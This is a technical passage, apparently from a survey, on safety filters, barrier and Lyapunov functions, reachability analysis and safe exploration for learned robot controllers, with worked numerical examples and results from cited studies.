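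Fikri tested the filter on a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot that had to stay within 8 cm of its starting point and within 0.25 radians (14°) of upright. The filter has to enforce both limits through the wheel torque, and a torque that helps with one can work against the other. Torque also changes the robot's speed before it changes its position, so the barrier condition has to restrict speed as well. With the gain Fikri chose, the robot's speed toward the position limit could be at most eight times the remaining distance per second.

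The hardest test combined a push of up to 12 newtons, a torque limit of 1.18 N·m and 16 combinations of 0.35% errors in the model's coefficients. The robot broke a limit in all 16 cases without the filter and in none with it. In the worst run, the filter changed 14% of the inputs, and at one moment the allowed torques ranged only from 1.173 to 1.180 N·m. When Fikri replaced the linear plant with the robot's nonlinear equations and kept the same filter, the filter ran out of allowed inputs in 8 of the 16 cases. The reserve of 0.6% of maximum torque was too small to cover the terms that the linear model leaves out.

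### Reachability-based filters

*Reachability analysis* computes the states from which the system can avoid failure forever. For the wall at 1.2, the calculation starts with every state up to the wall and removes those from which every allowed input leads past it. This leaves |x| ≤ 1.18. From some of the remaining states, every allowed input leads to a removed state, so the next pass leaves |x| ≤ 1.165, and further passes converge to |x| ≤ 1. Reachability analysis corrects the designer's mistake because it includes the input limit.

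The general version assigns each state the value

V(x) = max min h(x(t)),

where h is the margin to the failure, the minimum is over all future times and the maximum is over all policies within the input limits. If there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst ones. The filter passes a proposed input if it leads to a state with V ≥ 0, and otherwise applies the input that achieves the maximum.

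This produces the largest possible safe set, but the usual numerical methods divide the state space into a grid, and Wabersich and colleagues say these methods are practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables. For larger systems, a neural network can learn V and the corresponding fallback policy by reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) does this without equations of motion, on simulated robot tasks with more than 40 sensor readings. The learned filter greatly reduced violations during training, but a learned V has no formal guarantee.

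### Predictive filters that keep a backup trajectory

A *predictive filter* checks each proposed input as the policy runs, without needing the whole safe set in advance. It looks for a sequence of allowed inputs that would follow the proposed one, avoid every failure and end in a small control invariant set. If it finds one, it applies the proposed input and stores the sequence as a backup. Otherwise, it applies the first input of the stored backup, removes that input from the backup and adds one at the end that keeps the state in the small set. The filter therefore always has a safe continuation, provided that it found one at the start and that the model is right.

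A short prediction horizon makes this filter conservative. Suppose the state in the worked example must reach |x| ≤ 0.5 within 20 steps after the proposed input. At x = 0.9, the filter then accepts only inputs of −0.64 or lower, because recovery from states near 1 is slow. With 40 steps, it accepts any input up to −0.01. The filter accepts more of the policy's inputs with the longer horizon, but it needs more computation at every step.

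Searching for a safe sequence is difficult if the obstacles leave several separate ways through. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, draw N random sequences and intervene only if all of them fail. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − β, an intervention means that a further random draw would have had at most a probability ε of being safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 sequences. The bound limits unnecessary interventions, but only relative to the way the filter draws its sequences. In one simulation, a robot whose filter drew sequences around a single average path got stuck among obstacles. With sequences spread over several paths, it reached its goal.

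*Shield-Loco* (2026) adapts the predictive approach to legged robots. A planner chooses where each foot should land, and a learned policy turns these footholds into joint commands. The filter simulates the policy and robot together over a short horizon. If it predicts a violation, it searches for different footholds and leaves the learned policy unchanged.

### Switching to a backup controller

Searching for a backup sequence at every step can take too long. The *Simplex architecture*, an older design from software engineering, instead pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one. A decision module switches to the verified controller before the state leaves the region where that controller is safe.

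*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses simulation to decide when to switch to a backup policy. At each step, the algorithm predicts the state that the learned policy's input would produce, then simulates the backup policy from there for up to N steps. If the backup reaches a verified invariant set without a failure, the algorithm applies the learned policy's input. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's input for that step. The computation per step grows only in proportion to N, and if the simulation runs out of time, the algorithm can safely treat the state as unrecoverable. In the worked example, if the backup is full inward input, the algorithm would replace a proposed input of 1 at x = 0.9 with −1 instead of −0.4, because it switches policies and does not look for the nearest safe input.

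Bastani's backup has two parts. An LQR policy balances the system inside a region computed by sum-of-squares programming, and a recovery policy, which can itself be a neural network, tries to bring the system into that region. A bad recovery policy reduces performance but not safety, because the algorithm relies on it only from states where a simulation has shown that it works.

The simulated task was to move a cart to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians (8.6°) of upright. Bastani trained the policy on runs of 200 steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned policy alone spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. The safety proof requires an exact, deterministic model, and it is not strictly complete for the cart and pole because Bastani computed the verified region from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

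Pordal and colleagues blend the two controllers to avoid sudden switches. They compute an ellipsoidal invariant set and its backup controller together, and apply

u = (1 − α)u_policy + αu_backup.

The weight α is 0 deep inside the ellipsoid and rises to 1 at or before its edge. If both inputs are within the actuator limits, so is the blend. The filter is applied to a small quadrotor with two control loops. The outer loop corrects the position by commanding a tilt, and the inner loop produces that tilt. A large position error can make the outer loop command tilts that drive the inner loop out of the region where its stability proof holds, so the filter acts on the torques in the inner loop. In three simulated scenarios, including one with large position errors, the filter kept the rotation angle within its limit.

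### Tests on hardware and in simulated traffic

Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch ran their filter on an electric motor drive that updates its voltages every 150 microseconds. They solved the quadratic program in advance for all possible cases, so the drive only had to find which of 127 regions applied and evaluate a linear formula. This took at most 28 microseconds. Lower values of s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, as intended. The experiment shows that a filter can be fast enough for industrial electronics, but they don't report how often the drive violated its constraints or the filter intervened.

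*LEAP-CBF* (2026) compared its new filter with others on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which had to walk through four waypoints while a small drone kept turning towards it at random. The model used in training assumed that the drone would fly straight at constant speed. The new filter performed best on safety and progress to the last waypoint within 30 seconds. In one encounter, the drone turned into the robot's path, and the robot collided with it under a reachability-based filter but avoided it under the new one.

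*FAITH* (2026) put a learned filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints that used laser scans to avoid obstacles. If the filter's learned set of safe inputs is empty, it chooses an input close to the one with the lowest predicted peak harm. This is sensible, because a strict filter would have no input to choose. But the robot tests were demonstrations without safety statistics, and they did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

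Park and colleagues applied their filter to the output of a learned policy that controls vehicles at a junction without traffic lights, and ran 100 simulated test cases for each number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Cases with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 |

The filter prevented every collision. With five vehicles, it also intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended safely without it.

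### Keeping the system near its training data

Some filters aim to keep the system in states where the learned models are likely to be accurate. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) presents a method that learns a barrier function from recorded data alone, including camera-like images. The function is meant to be positive for states like those in the data and negative elsewhere. A quadratic program changes any input that would lead away from the data. The paper tests the method on simulated navigation and driving tasks.

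Such a filter addresses the first cause of failure, a model or policy that is wrong where it had little data. It does not address the input limit, because a state's distance from the data does not determine whether the plant can recover from it. In the worked example, if the recordings cover only |x| ≤ 0.3, the filter would block many states from which the plant could easily return. If the recordings include failed runs, they might extend to |x| = 1.2, and the filter would then permit states from which no policy can recover.

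The data region may not be control invariant either. For example, the data for the 0.5 m pendulum, whose motor can supply half the gravity torque on a horizontal rod, might cover leans up to 20° and speeds up to 60° per second. That includes a rod leaning 20° and falling at 50° per second, but at that lean the motor can only stop a fall slower than about 38° per second. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* therefore does not claim to guarantee that the system will stay near its data. An engineer who wants both kinds of protection needs a control invariant set inside the data region.

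### Lost performance

A filter can make a policy perform worse at its task. Bastani's shielded cart travelled less far than the unshielded one in the original 200-step test, where the learned policy was safe even without a shield. When the shield had no recovery policy, the cart hardly moved, because the shield kept it in the small region around balance.

A policy can be trained with the safety filter in place. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that if the filter is permissive enough, the best policy under it earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In their simulations, policies trained with a filter scored 136 on each of two cart-and-pole tasks, while policies trained without safety constraints scored 137 and 141. On a running robot with a speed limit, the score fell from 10,194 without constraints to 2,710 with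 the filter. Nearly all of that loss comes from the speed limit itself, since the unconstrained robot broke it on 98% of steps and a policy trained with penalties for breaking it scored only 2,751.

If a filter turns many different proposals into the same input, training cannot distinguish the better proposals from the worse, just as it cannot distinguish commands beyond an actuator's limit. In 4 of 10 cart-and-pole runs, Kushwaha and Biron's policy never learned the task. When they subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's correction, all four runs succeeded. On the quadrotor tasks, policies trained this way were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on average in any task, even with the filter switched off.

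### Intervening too late

Most filters either pass an input unchanged or override it, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out. A filter that waits until the last safe moment to override depends on its correction taking effect immediately.

Suppose every input in the worked example reaches the plant one step late, and the policy always proposes u = 1 from x = 0. With s = 1, the filter lets the state reach 0.949. Because the filter's correction arrives a step late, the state then reaches 1.14, from which it cannot recover. With s = 0.2, the filter starts correcting early enough that the state approaches 0.95 without crossing it, but it also restricts the policy at states where it was in no danger.

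Real plants have delays in their sensors and computers as well as their actuators. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides a correct calculation: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the actuators can deliver, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The model must still include known delays even if the filter intervenes early. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a one-step delay made 93% of filtered episodes unsafe on one cart-and-pole task and 100% on the other, even when the filter used the simulator's own physical equations. The same delay caused no protected violations on the quadrotors.

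### A wrong model in the filter

A filter uses a model to predict the next state, so a wrong model can make it approve a dangerous input. If the factor in the worked example is 1.11 instead of 1.1, the recoverable states shrink to |x| < 0.91. At x = 0.9, the filter still applies −0.4, and the true next state is 0.959, from which the plant cannot return.

Engineers usually add a margin to the barrier condition to cover the model's error. Kushwaha and Biron set theirs to cover 95% of the errors in the data used to calibrate it. In quadrotor tasks, the margin covered as little as 3% of the model's errors on policies that reinforcement learning later produced. They traced this to the data, which came from a working policy with very little random noise. Only about 3% of the variation in the inputs was independent of the state, so the fit could not separate the effect of the motors from the effect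 of the state. For one of the four motors, the model's estimated effect had the wrong sign. The same lack of variety hides an expert's corrections in behaviour cloning, and the remedy is similar. Much stronger noise during data collection raised typical coverage to between 88% and 96%.

Enlarging the margin instead worked less well. Margins recomputed on the new policy's data were 5 to 13 times larger, and in one task the largest correction the actuators could make in a single step was 0.71 times the margin. A margin wide enough to cover a bad model's errors can therefore require a larger correction than the actuators can make.

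An accurate model of the original plant does not help if the plant changes. Kushwaha and Biron made the simulated quadrotor 5% heavier without adjusting the filter. Thrust was limited to within 10% of the level needed to hover at the original weight, so the extra weight used up half of the spare lift. The filtered policy broke its altitude limit in every three-dimensional test. Replacing the learned model with the simulator's equations for the original weight made no difference. Policies trained with penalties and no filter failed in 65% and 73% of episodes on the same two tasks, so the heavier quadrotor could stay safe at least some of the time.

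A filter also enforces only the limits that the engineer gives it. On the three-dimensional quadrotor tasks, the filtered policies at the original weight never broke the filter's limits, but they exceeded other limits on speed, angle or rotation rate on 6.3% and 12.6% of steps.

Kushwaha and Biron account for model error by testing the complete closed loop. They fix the policy and the filter, run new episodes and count the unsafe ones. If at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe, they can state with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is no more than 5%, however inaccurate the model is. If a setting passes, they try a smaller margin on fresh episodes and keep the last margin that passes. Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed. The result holds only for the plant and the range of starting states used in the test, and the policy must be tested again after any further training.

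## Can further training widen the region in which a policy is safe?

A safety filter keeps the system inside a region that an engineer has verified. Further training can enlarge that region. A better policy can enlarge the region of attraction itself, and a better model or Lyapunov function can let the engineer verify more of it.

Engineers use two main methods to widen the region in which a policy is safe. They can run the real system only inside its verified region and use the measurements to extend that region, or they can train the policy from a wide range of starting states in simulation, where a fall does no damage.

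### Expanding a safe region from the inside

Take the plant from the last section and add an unknown model error g:

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u + g(x), with |u| ≤ 1.

The engineer knows only that g(0) = 0 and that g changes by at most 0.1 per unit of x. In fact g is zero everywhere, so the recoverable states are again those with |x| < 1. Let the policy be u = −5x, cut off at ±1, and let V = |x|.

At x = 0.5, full inward input takes the state to 0.45 + g(0.5). As far as the engineer knows, g(0.5) could be 0.05, which would leave the state at 0.5. V is certain to decrease only when |x| is below 0.5, so this is the first verified region.

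Suppose the engineer now measures the plant just inside 0.5 and finds that g is zero there. At x = 0.7, g can then be at most 0.02, and the next state is at most 0.69, so V decreases. The same calculation shows that V decreases up to 0.75. A measurement there extends the region to 0.875, and each further measurement halves the remaining distance to 1. Six measurements on each side extend the region to 0.992, and the state never leaves the region already verified. If each measurement could be wrong by 0.01, the region would stop growing at 0.9.

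*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves the general version by induction. A new state s joins the certified set only if some certified state s′ satisfies

l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h,

where l is a lower confidence bound on a measure of safety, L limits how fast that measure can change, and h is the lowest acceptable value. If the confidence bounds are correct everywhere, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ, each addition to the set is safe because the states before it were.

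### The 2017 algorithm

Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm applies this idea to a policy that changes as it learns. It starts with a Lyapunov function V and an initial policy that works in a small region around the operating point. It uses a Gaussian process to model the difference between the prior model and the true plant.

For every state x and input u, the Gaussian process gives a predicted next state μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u). The value of V after one step should then lie in the interval

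V(μ(x, u)) ± L_V β σ(x, u),

where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and β is a confidence factor that sets how wide the interval is. The algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the bounds never become looser.

The algorithm then updates the policy. Ideally, it would choose the policy and the level c together, making c as large as possible while V is certain to decrease throughout the sublevel set V ≤ c. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so in practice the algorithm adjusts a neural-network policy by gradient descent to reduce its predicted long-term cost, with a penalty based on the upper bound on V at the next time step.

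With the policy fixed, the algorithm finds the largest sublevel set that passes the grid check described earlier, and this set becomes the new verified region. If the update shrinks the region, the engineer can go back to the previous policy, which is still safe in its own region.

The algorithm then considers every pair of a state and an input for which the upper bound on the next value of V is at most c, and takes a measurement at the pair with the widest interval. It updates the Gaussian process with the result and repeats the cycle.

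The chosen input only has to leave the state somewhere the current policy can take over, even if it doesn't move the state towards the origin. In the worked example, before any measurements, the algorithm could test every allowed input at x = 0.3, because even a full outward push would take the state no further than 0.46. At x = 0.45, it could test only inputs of −0.4 or lower.

### What the exploration theorem guarantees

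The theorem assumes a deterministic plant whose state the controller can measure completely, apart from limited random noise. The plant and the policy must be Lipschitz continuous, and the engineer must supply a suitable V. The engineer must also know a bound B on the model error, measured in a norm that depends on the kernel and is larger for more irregular functions. The confidence factor after n measurements is then

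β = B + 4ν√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where ν is the noise level and γ is the most that the measurements taken so far could reveal about the plant.

Under these assumptions, three guarantees hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. Every region the algorithm verifies lies inside the true region of attraction, no measurement takes the system out of that region, and after a finite number of measurements the algorithm has explored at least as much as an ideal explorer could. The ideal explorer starts with the same safe set and the same V, and can learn the value of V after a step to within an error of ε.

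The number of measurements can be very large. It grows with the number of state-input pairs on the grid, and halving ε more than quadruples it. A pendulum with 10,000 grid states and ten possible inputs could have up to 100,000 pairs.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can take the system to any state it selects for measurement. In the worked example, the engineer placed the plant just inside 0.5. If the plant had to get there by itself, it could go only to about 0.45 while allowing for the worst possible g, and it would have to measure there before going further. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2017 method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every step.

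### The 2017 experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues first ran the algorithm on a system with one state variable and limited input. The initial policy was safe only in a small interval. After 30 evaluations, the algorithm had reached the largest safe set available to it without testing any unsafe state-action pairs.

The second experiment was the pendulum simulation described at the start, where the initial policy pushes too weakly because its model has too low a mass and no friction. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Over the course of 50 data points, the verified region grew well beyond the initial one and stayed inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also brought the rod upright much better than the initial policy, and the rod never fell during learning.

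The practical version keeps the rule that every measurement must be safe, but it no longer guarantees full exploration. It also fixes β at 2, because the theoretical value is so conservative that learning would be slow. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed value gives a high probability of decrease at each state separately, rather than at all states together.

The difference can be large. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations 2.3% of the time. On a grid of 10,000 states, the upper bound would therefore be too low at 230 states on average. These errors would tend to occur together, since neighbouring states have similar errors, and the margin for the grid would cover some of them. Still, the theorem's 1 − δ guarantee does not apply to the pendulum run. The evidence for safety there is that a check against the simulator found no unsafe states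 in the final region.

### Fitting the Lyapunov function to the region

Even with unlimited data, the 2017 method can verify only sublevel sets of the V it uses. If V is quadratic, these sets are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid that fits inside the true region of attraction may leave out much of it. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, train V to match the shape of the region.

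The method defines V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network that returns zero only at the origin, so V is positive everywhere else whatever the weights. Training starts from the largest sublevel set that passes the grid check. The algorithm samples states in and just outside this set and simulates them for a fixed number of steps. States that end up inside the set are safe, because the closed loop will carry them from there to the origin. Training then reshapes V so that a sublevel set includes the safe states and excludes the others, and a new grid check determines how much of that set is valid.

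Richards and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit and a fixed LQR policy. After 18 rounds, the verified region covered most of the true region of attraction. Both a quadratic V and a sixth-degree polynomial from sum-of-squares programming covered less. The polynomial did badly because the software could not include the torque limit, so it fitted V to a pendulum with unlimited torque.

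A round of training can shrink the verified region if V stops decreasing somewhere, usually near the origin. Because the policy was fixed, training enlarged only the verified region, not the region of attraction. It also simulated states outside the verified region, which would be risky to visit on a real machine. Richards and colleagues suggest simulating with the Gaussian process's mean prediction when the plant is unknown.

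### Newer methods and hardware tests

The 2017 and 2018 experiments used only simulated systems with one or two state variables. Wendl and colleagues avoid the grid by not computing a safe region explicitly. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious backup policy, which may come from recorded data or a simulator. A learned model predicts how the plant will move and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

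Unsafe behaviour has a cost, and each episode has a budget d. At step t, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate Q of the future cost if it applies the proposed input and then follows the backup policy. It applies the proposed input only if

cost so far + γᵗQ(x, u) < d,

where γ is now a discount factor slightly below 1. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Q includes a penalty for model uncertainty, so unfamiliar states look expensive. The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the backup would have to step in. It therefore learns to rely on the backup only when it cannot safely do better.

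Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within the budget in every episode of learning. This is weaker than staying inside a region of attraction, because the budget applies to the average cost. Suppose every step after a fall costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A fall at the start then has a total discounted cost of 100, so a budget of 1 would allow such a fall in 1% of episodes.

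SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on standard simulated tasks, and Wendl and colleagues also used it for safe learning on real hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports safe and efficient exploration on a real robot. Its method samples a finite number of plant models consistent with the data and requires the policy to satisfy the safety constraints on all of them.

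Both methods can use neural networks to model the plant, which lets them handle more state variables than a grid could. But their guarantees hold only if the true plant lies within the learned model's uncertainty. An ensemble's reported uncertainty can level off outside its training data while its error keeps growing, as it did in the carbon-crystal tests. The hardware tests are encouraging, but they do not show that the uncertainty estimates were correct at states the robots never visited.

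### Safe behaviour that careful exploration cannot find

Exploration that starts inside the initial safe region can reach only states connected to it through other safe states. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a gap in the road. At low speed it can stop in time, and at very high speed it can jump across, but at any speed in between it falls in. A learner that raises the speed gradually and stays safe will never discover the jump. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) states more generally that no algorithm can discover a separate group of safe policies if testing them would first require using policies that may be unsafe.

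*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) drops the requirement that the system never fail during learning. The learner follows an existing policy wherever its current estimate of the safe inputs allows. When a run fails, the learner rules out the input responsible. Like DAgger, this method collects data in the states the policy actually reaches. The learner only has to identify the dangerous inputs that the policy would otherwise prefer to the best safe one.

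The method's test case was a toy hovering craft with one state variable. In 20 episodes of at most ten steps each, the learner collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final policy was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible. Its control inputs differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the input range on average, even though the learner's estimate of the safe set was 43% too small. Four failures are acceptable for a toy problem or a robot that can fall without breaking, but for an aircraft they would have to happen in a simulator.

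### Training over a wide range of states in simulation

In simulation, a training episode can start from any state. Xu and Tran began every episode with the pendulum almost upright and ended it at a lean of 11.5°. Training over a wide range would instead start the pendulum at large leans and high speeds. Similarly, a legged robot could start on its back, and a drone could start upside down. Starting in these states gives the learner data that a working controller normally avoids collecting, without requiring the grid check or a chain of safe steps to reach them.

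A wide range of starting states is not enough, however, because how they are chosen also matters. When Li and colleagues applied their two-stage method to a pendulum on a cart, the final region of attraction filled less than 1% of the box of training states. Random starts would therefore nearly always lie outside the region, and almost all of them would end in failure. Training only on states inside the region would not push the policy to enlarge it.

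Li and colleagues deal with both problems through the sampling described earlier, which mixes states from inside and outside the estimated region. When they sampled at random instead, training failed completely on the cart and pendulum and on a drone with six state variables.

They also trained a policy with limited inputs for a drone with 12 state variables. No earlier method in their comparison had produced a region of attraction for this drone. They simulated more than a million trajectories starting in the estimated region, and all of them returned to the operating point.

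### Combining a local controller with a wide-range policy

A policy trained over a wide range can bring the system close to its operating point and then fail to settle there. In the worked plant without model error, x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, the policy u = −kx is stable near zero only if k is between 1 and 21. If training produces k = 25, each correction overshoots, and the state ends up jumping between about +0.048 and −0.048 forever. This would barely affect a reward based on the squared distance from zero, since 0.048² is only 0.0023.

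*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that builds the correct local slope into the policy. While an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is training over the whole domain, the method records what happens whenever the state comes near the operating point. It first applies zero input there to measure how the plant moves by itself, then nonzero inputs to measure their effect. It fits a linear model to these data and calculates the LQR gain K from it.

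The training objective then includes two more terms. One penalises differences between the policy's slope at nearby states and the LQR gain, and the other penalises a nonzero output at the operating point. After training, the method removes the exploration noise and subtracts any output that remains at the operating point, so that this point is an exact equilibrium. A tanh keeps the commands within the input limits.

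In simulations of several systems, some with many state variables, this method stabilised the operating point and outperformed two widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation. Quartz and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to verify that the learned policies were stable. They recommend learning the local model and the wide-range policy at the same time, because a policy that has the local gain from the start collects most of its data near the operating point and performs poorly farther out.

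Learning the local model is safest in simulation, because the method collects data for the first part of the model with zero input, and a real upright pendulum would begin to fall each time.

An older design keeps the two controllers separate and switches between them. Åström and Furuta's energy-based policy swings the pendulum up and hands it over to a balancing policy, and Bastani's recovery policy does the same for an LQR policy. The combined region includes every state from which the first policy reaches the second one's region of attraction. However, even a perfect balancing policy cannot catch a rod that passes upright faster than the limit calculated earlier.

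*Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control* (Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020) extends an existing controller by predicting ahead. If a controller for the plant in the worked example is safe for |x| ≤ 0.5, one full inward input brings any state up to 0.545 into that set, so those states are recoverable too. Adding them and repeating the calculation gives 0.587, then 0.624, and after 20 rounds 0.926. The actual method learns V and a model of the plant from an existing controller's data, then chooses each input by optimising a short prediction whose final state is scored with V. Because V is a trained network, the estimated region can also shrink between rounds. In simulations of a vehicle and a torque-limited pendulum, the stable region could be larger than the original controller's, even though the original looked further ahead.

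### Can many successful trials replace a proof?

A region verified from the inside comes with a proof that depends on assumptions about the plant, while a policy trained over a wide range often comes only with a success rate.

Li and colleagues used three tests of increasing strictness. The first simulates trajectories from random starts in the region. The second uses gradients to search for states where V does not decrease, and the third is a formal proof. The table shows the share of training runs for the pendulum on a cart that passed each test.

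| Training method | Trajectories return | Search finds no violation | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first stage, every simulated trajectory returned to the operating point, but the search still found states where V increased. The drone with 12 state variables gave the same result even after both stages. These findings are consistent because the system can return even if V rises briefly on the way. A violation therefore shows that V is not a valid proof, but not that the policy fails. The simulations cannot rule out failure from untested starting states.

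Random testing can put an upper bound on how often such failures occur. If a million independent trials produce none, the failure rate is below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion trials. The bound applies only to starts drawn in the same way as those in the test, which matters a great deal in 12 dimensions. If the starts are spread evenly over a region, 72% lie in its outermost tenth and only 0.02% in its inner half. A real drone spends most of its time near the operating point, and a gust could push it towards one kind of state much more often than that state would appear in an evenly spread sample.

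Formal proofs avoid this dependence on sampling, but their computing time grows quickly for more complex systems. Li and colleagues' verifier took less than four seconds for the pendulum, about 21 hours for the pendulum on a cart, and about 58 hours for the drone with six state variables. For the drone, they proved only that the state can never leave a smaller inner region. They did this by checking that V decreases in a very thin shell at the region's edge, which does not show that the state returns to the operating point. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) also describes certification as computationally challenging when the policy and all parts of the certificate are learned together.

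Mittal and colleagues argue that tests on held-out states can be a faster and effective substitute for formal verification while V is being trained. However, their stability theorem assumes that V has passed formal verification, and they say that a high-probability certificate from sampling is not enough. Trials are therefore a good way to choose between candidate policies and find faults early. They can also support a claim about the average failure rate, which may be all that some applications need, but they cannot show that every state in a region is safe.

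### Is the simulator accurate at extreme states?

Simulated trajectories, however many are run, cannot reveal an error in the simulator, and neither can a formal proof. Training over a wider region depends heavily on the simulator because it includes the states where engineers have the fewest measurements. Air drag, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed, so it is about 100 times as strong at 10 m/s as at 1 m/s. A drone simulator that omitted drag could match every test near hover and still be badly wrong in a fast tumble.

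An engineer can train on many versions of the plant. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a policy and a Lyapunov function over a range of plant parameters as well as states. Like the method of Li and colleagues, it first searches for a policy that works across the domain, then refines that policy to enlarge the region of attraction. The policy and the Lyapunov function both depend on the plant parameters, so the controller needs their current values as inputs.

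The range of plants used in training has to include the true plant. Suppose an engineer trains on versions of the example plant with growth factors of 1.09, 1.10 and 1.11. The recoverable limit is 0.1 divided by the growth factor minus 1, so a policy that is safe on all three could be safe up to about |x| = 0.91. If the true factor is 1.12, the limit is about 0.83, and the policy will fail from states with |x| between 0.83 and 0.91.

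Another approach is to prove stability for a learned model and then allow for its error. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues that uses Lipschitz bounds to transfer the guarantee from the learned model to the true plant. Mittal and colleagues' theorem gives a similar allowance for their predictive controller, but if the plant amplifies errors, the allowance shrinks as the controller predicts more steps ahead. If the plant amplifies errors by 10% per step, the theorem allows less than half as much model error for a ten-step prediction as for a one-step prediction.

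Exploration from the inside has an advantage here because its measurements come from the real plant, and the model can be corrected with them as the system moves gradually into unfamiliar states. But it also relies on an assumption about how fast the plant can change between measurements. In the worked example, if g could change by 0.3 per unit of x instead of 0.1, the first verified region should have been only |x| < 0.25.

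The two routes can also work together. SOOPER can use a policy trained in simulation as its backup and then improve on it with data from exploring the real system. The simulator then only has to be good enough to produce a cautious policy that works on the real system.

### The limit on both routes

As the measurements accumulate, the exploration in the worked example and the repeated one-step prediction both approach |x| = 1. Neither can pass it, because it is the edge of the null controllable region. A closely related limit is the *viability kernel*, Massiani and colleagues' term for the largest safe set that reachability analysis can find. From any state outside it, the system fails within a finite time, whatever the policy does.

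This limit affects how to interpret a success rate. If a test draws starts evenly from |x| ≤ 1.2, a sixth of them are unrecoverable, so even a perfect policy succeeds only 83% of the time, and one that scores 80% has almost no room to improve. A policy that scores 95% on starts drawn from |x| ≤ 0.8 is worse, because all its failures start from recoverable states. More training can help the second policy, but the first would need a stronger actuator to recover from many more of its starts.
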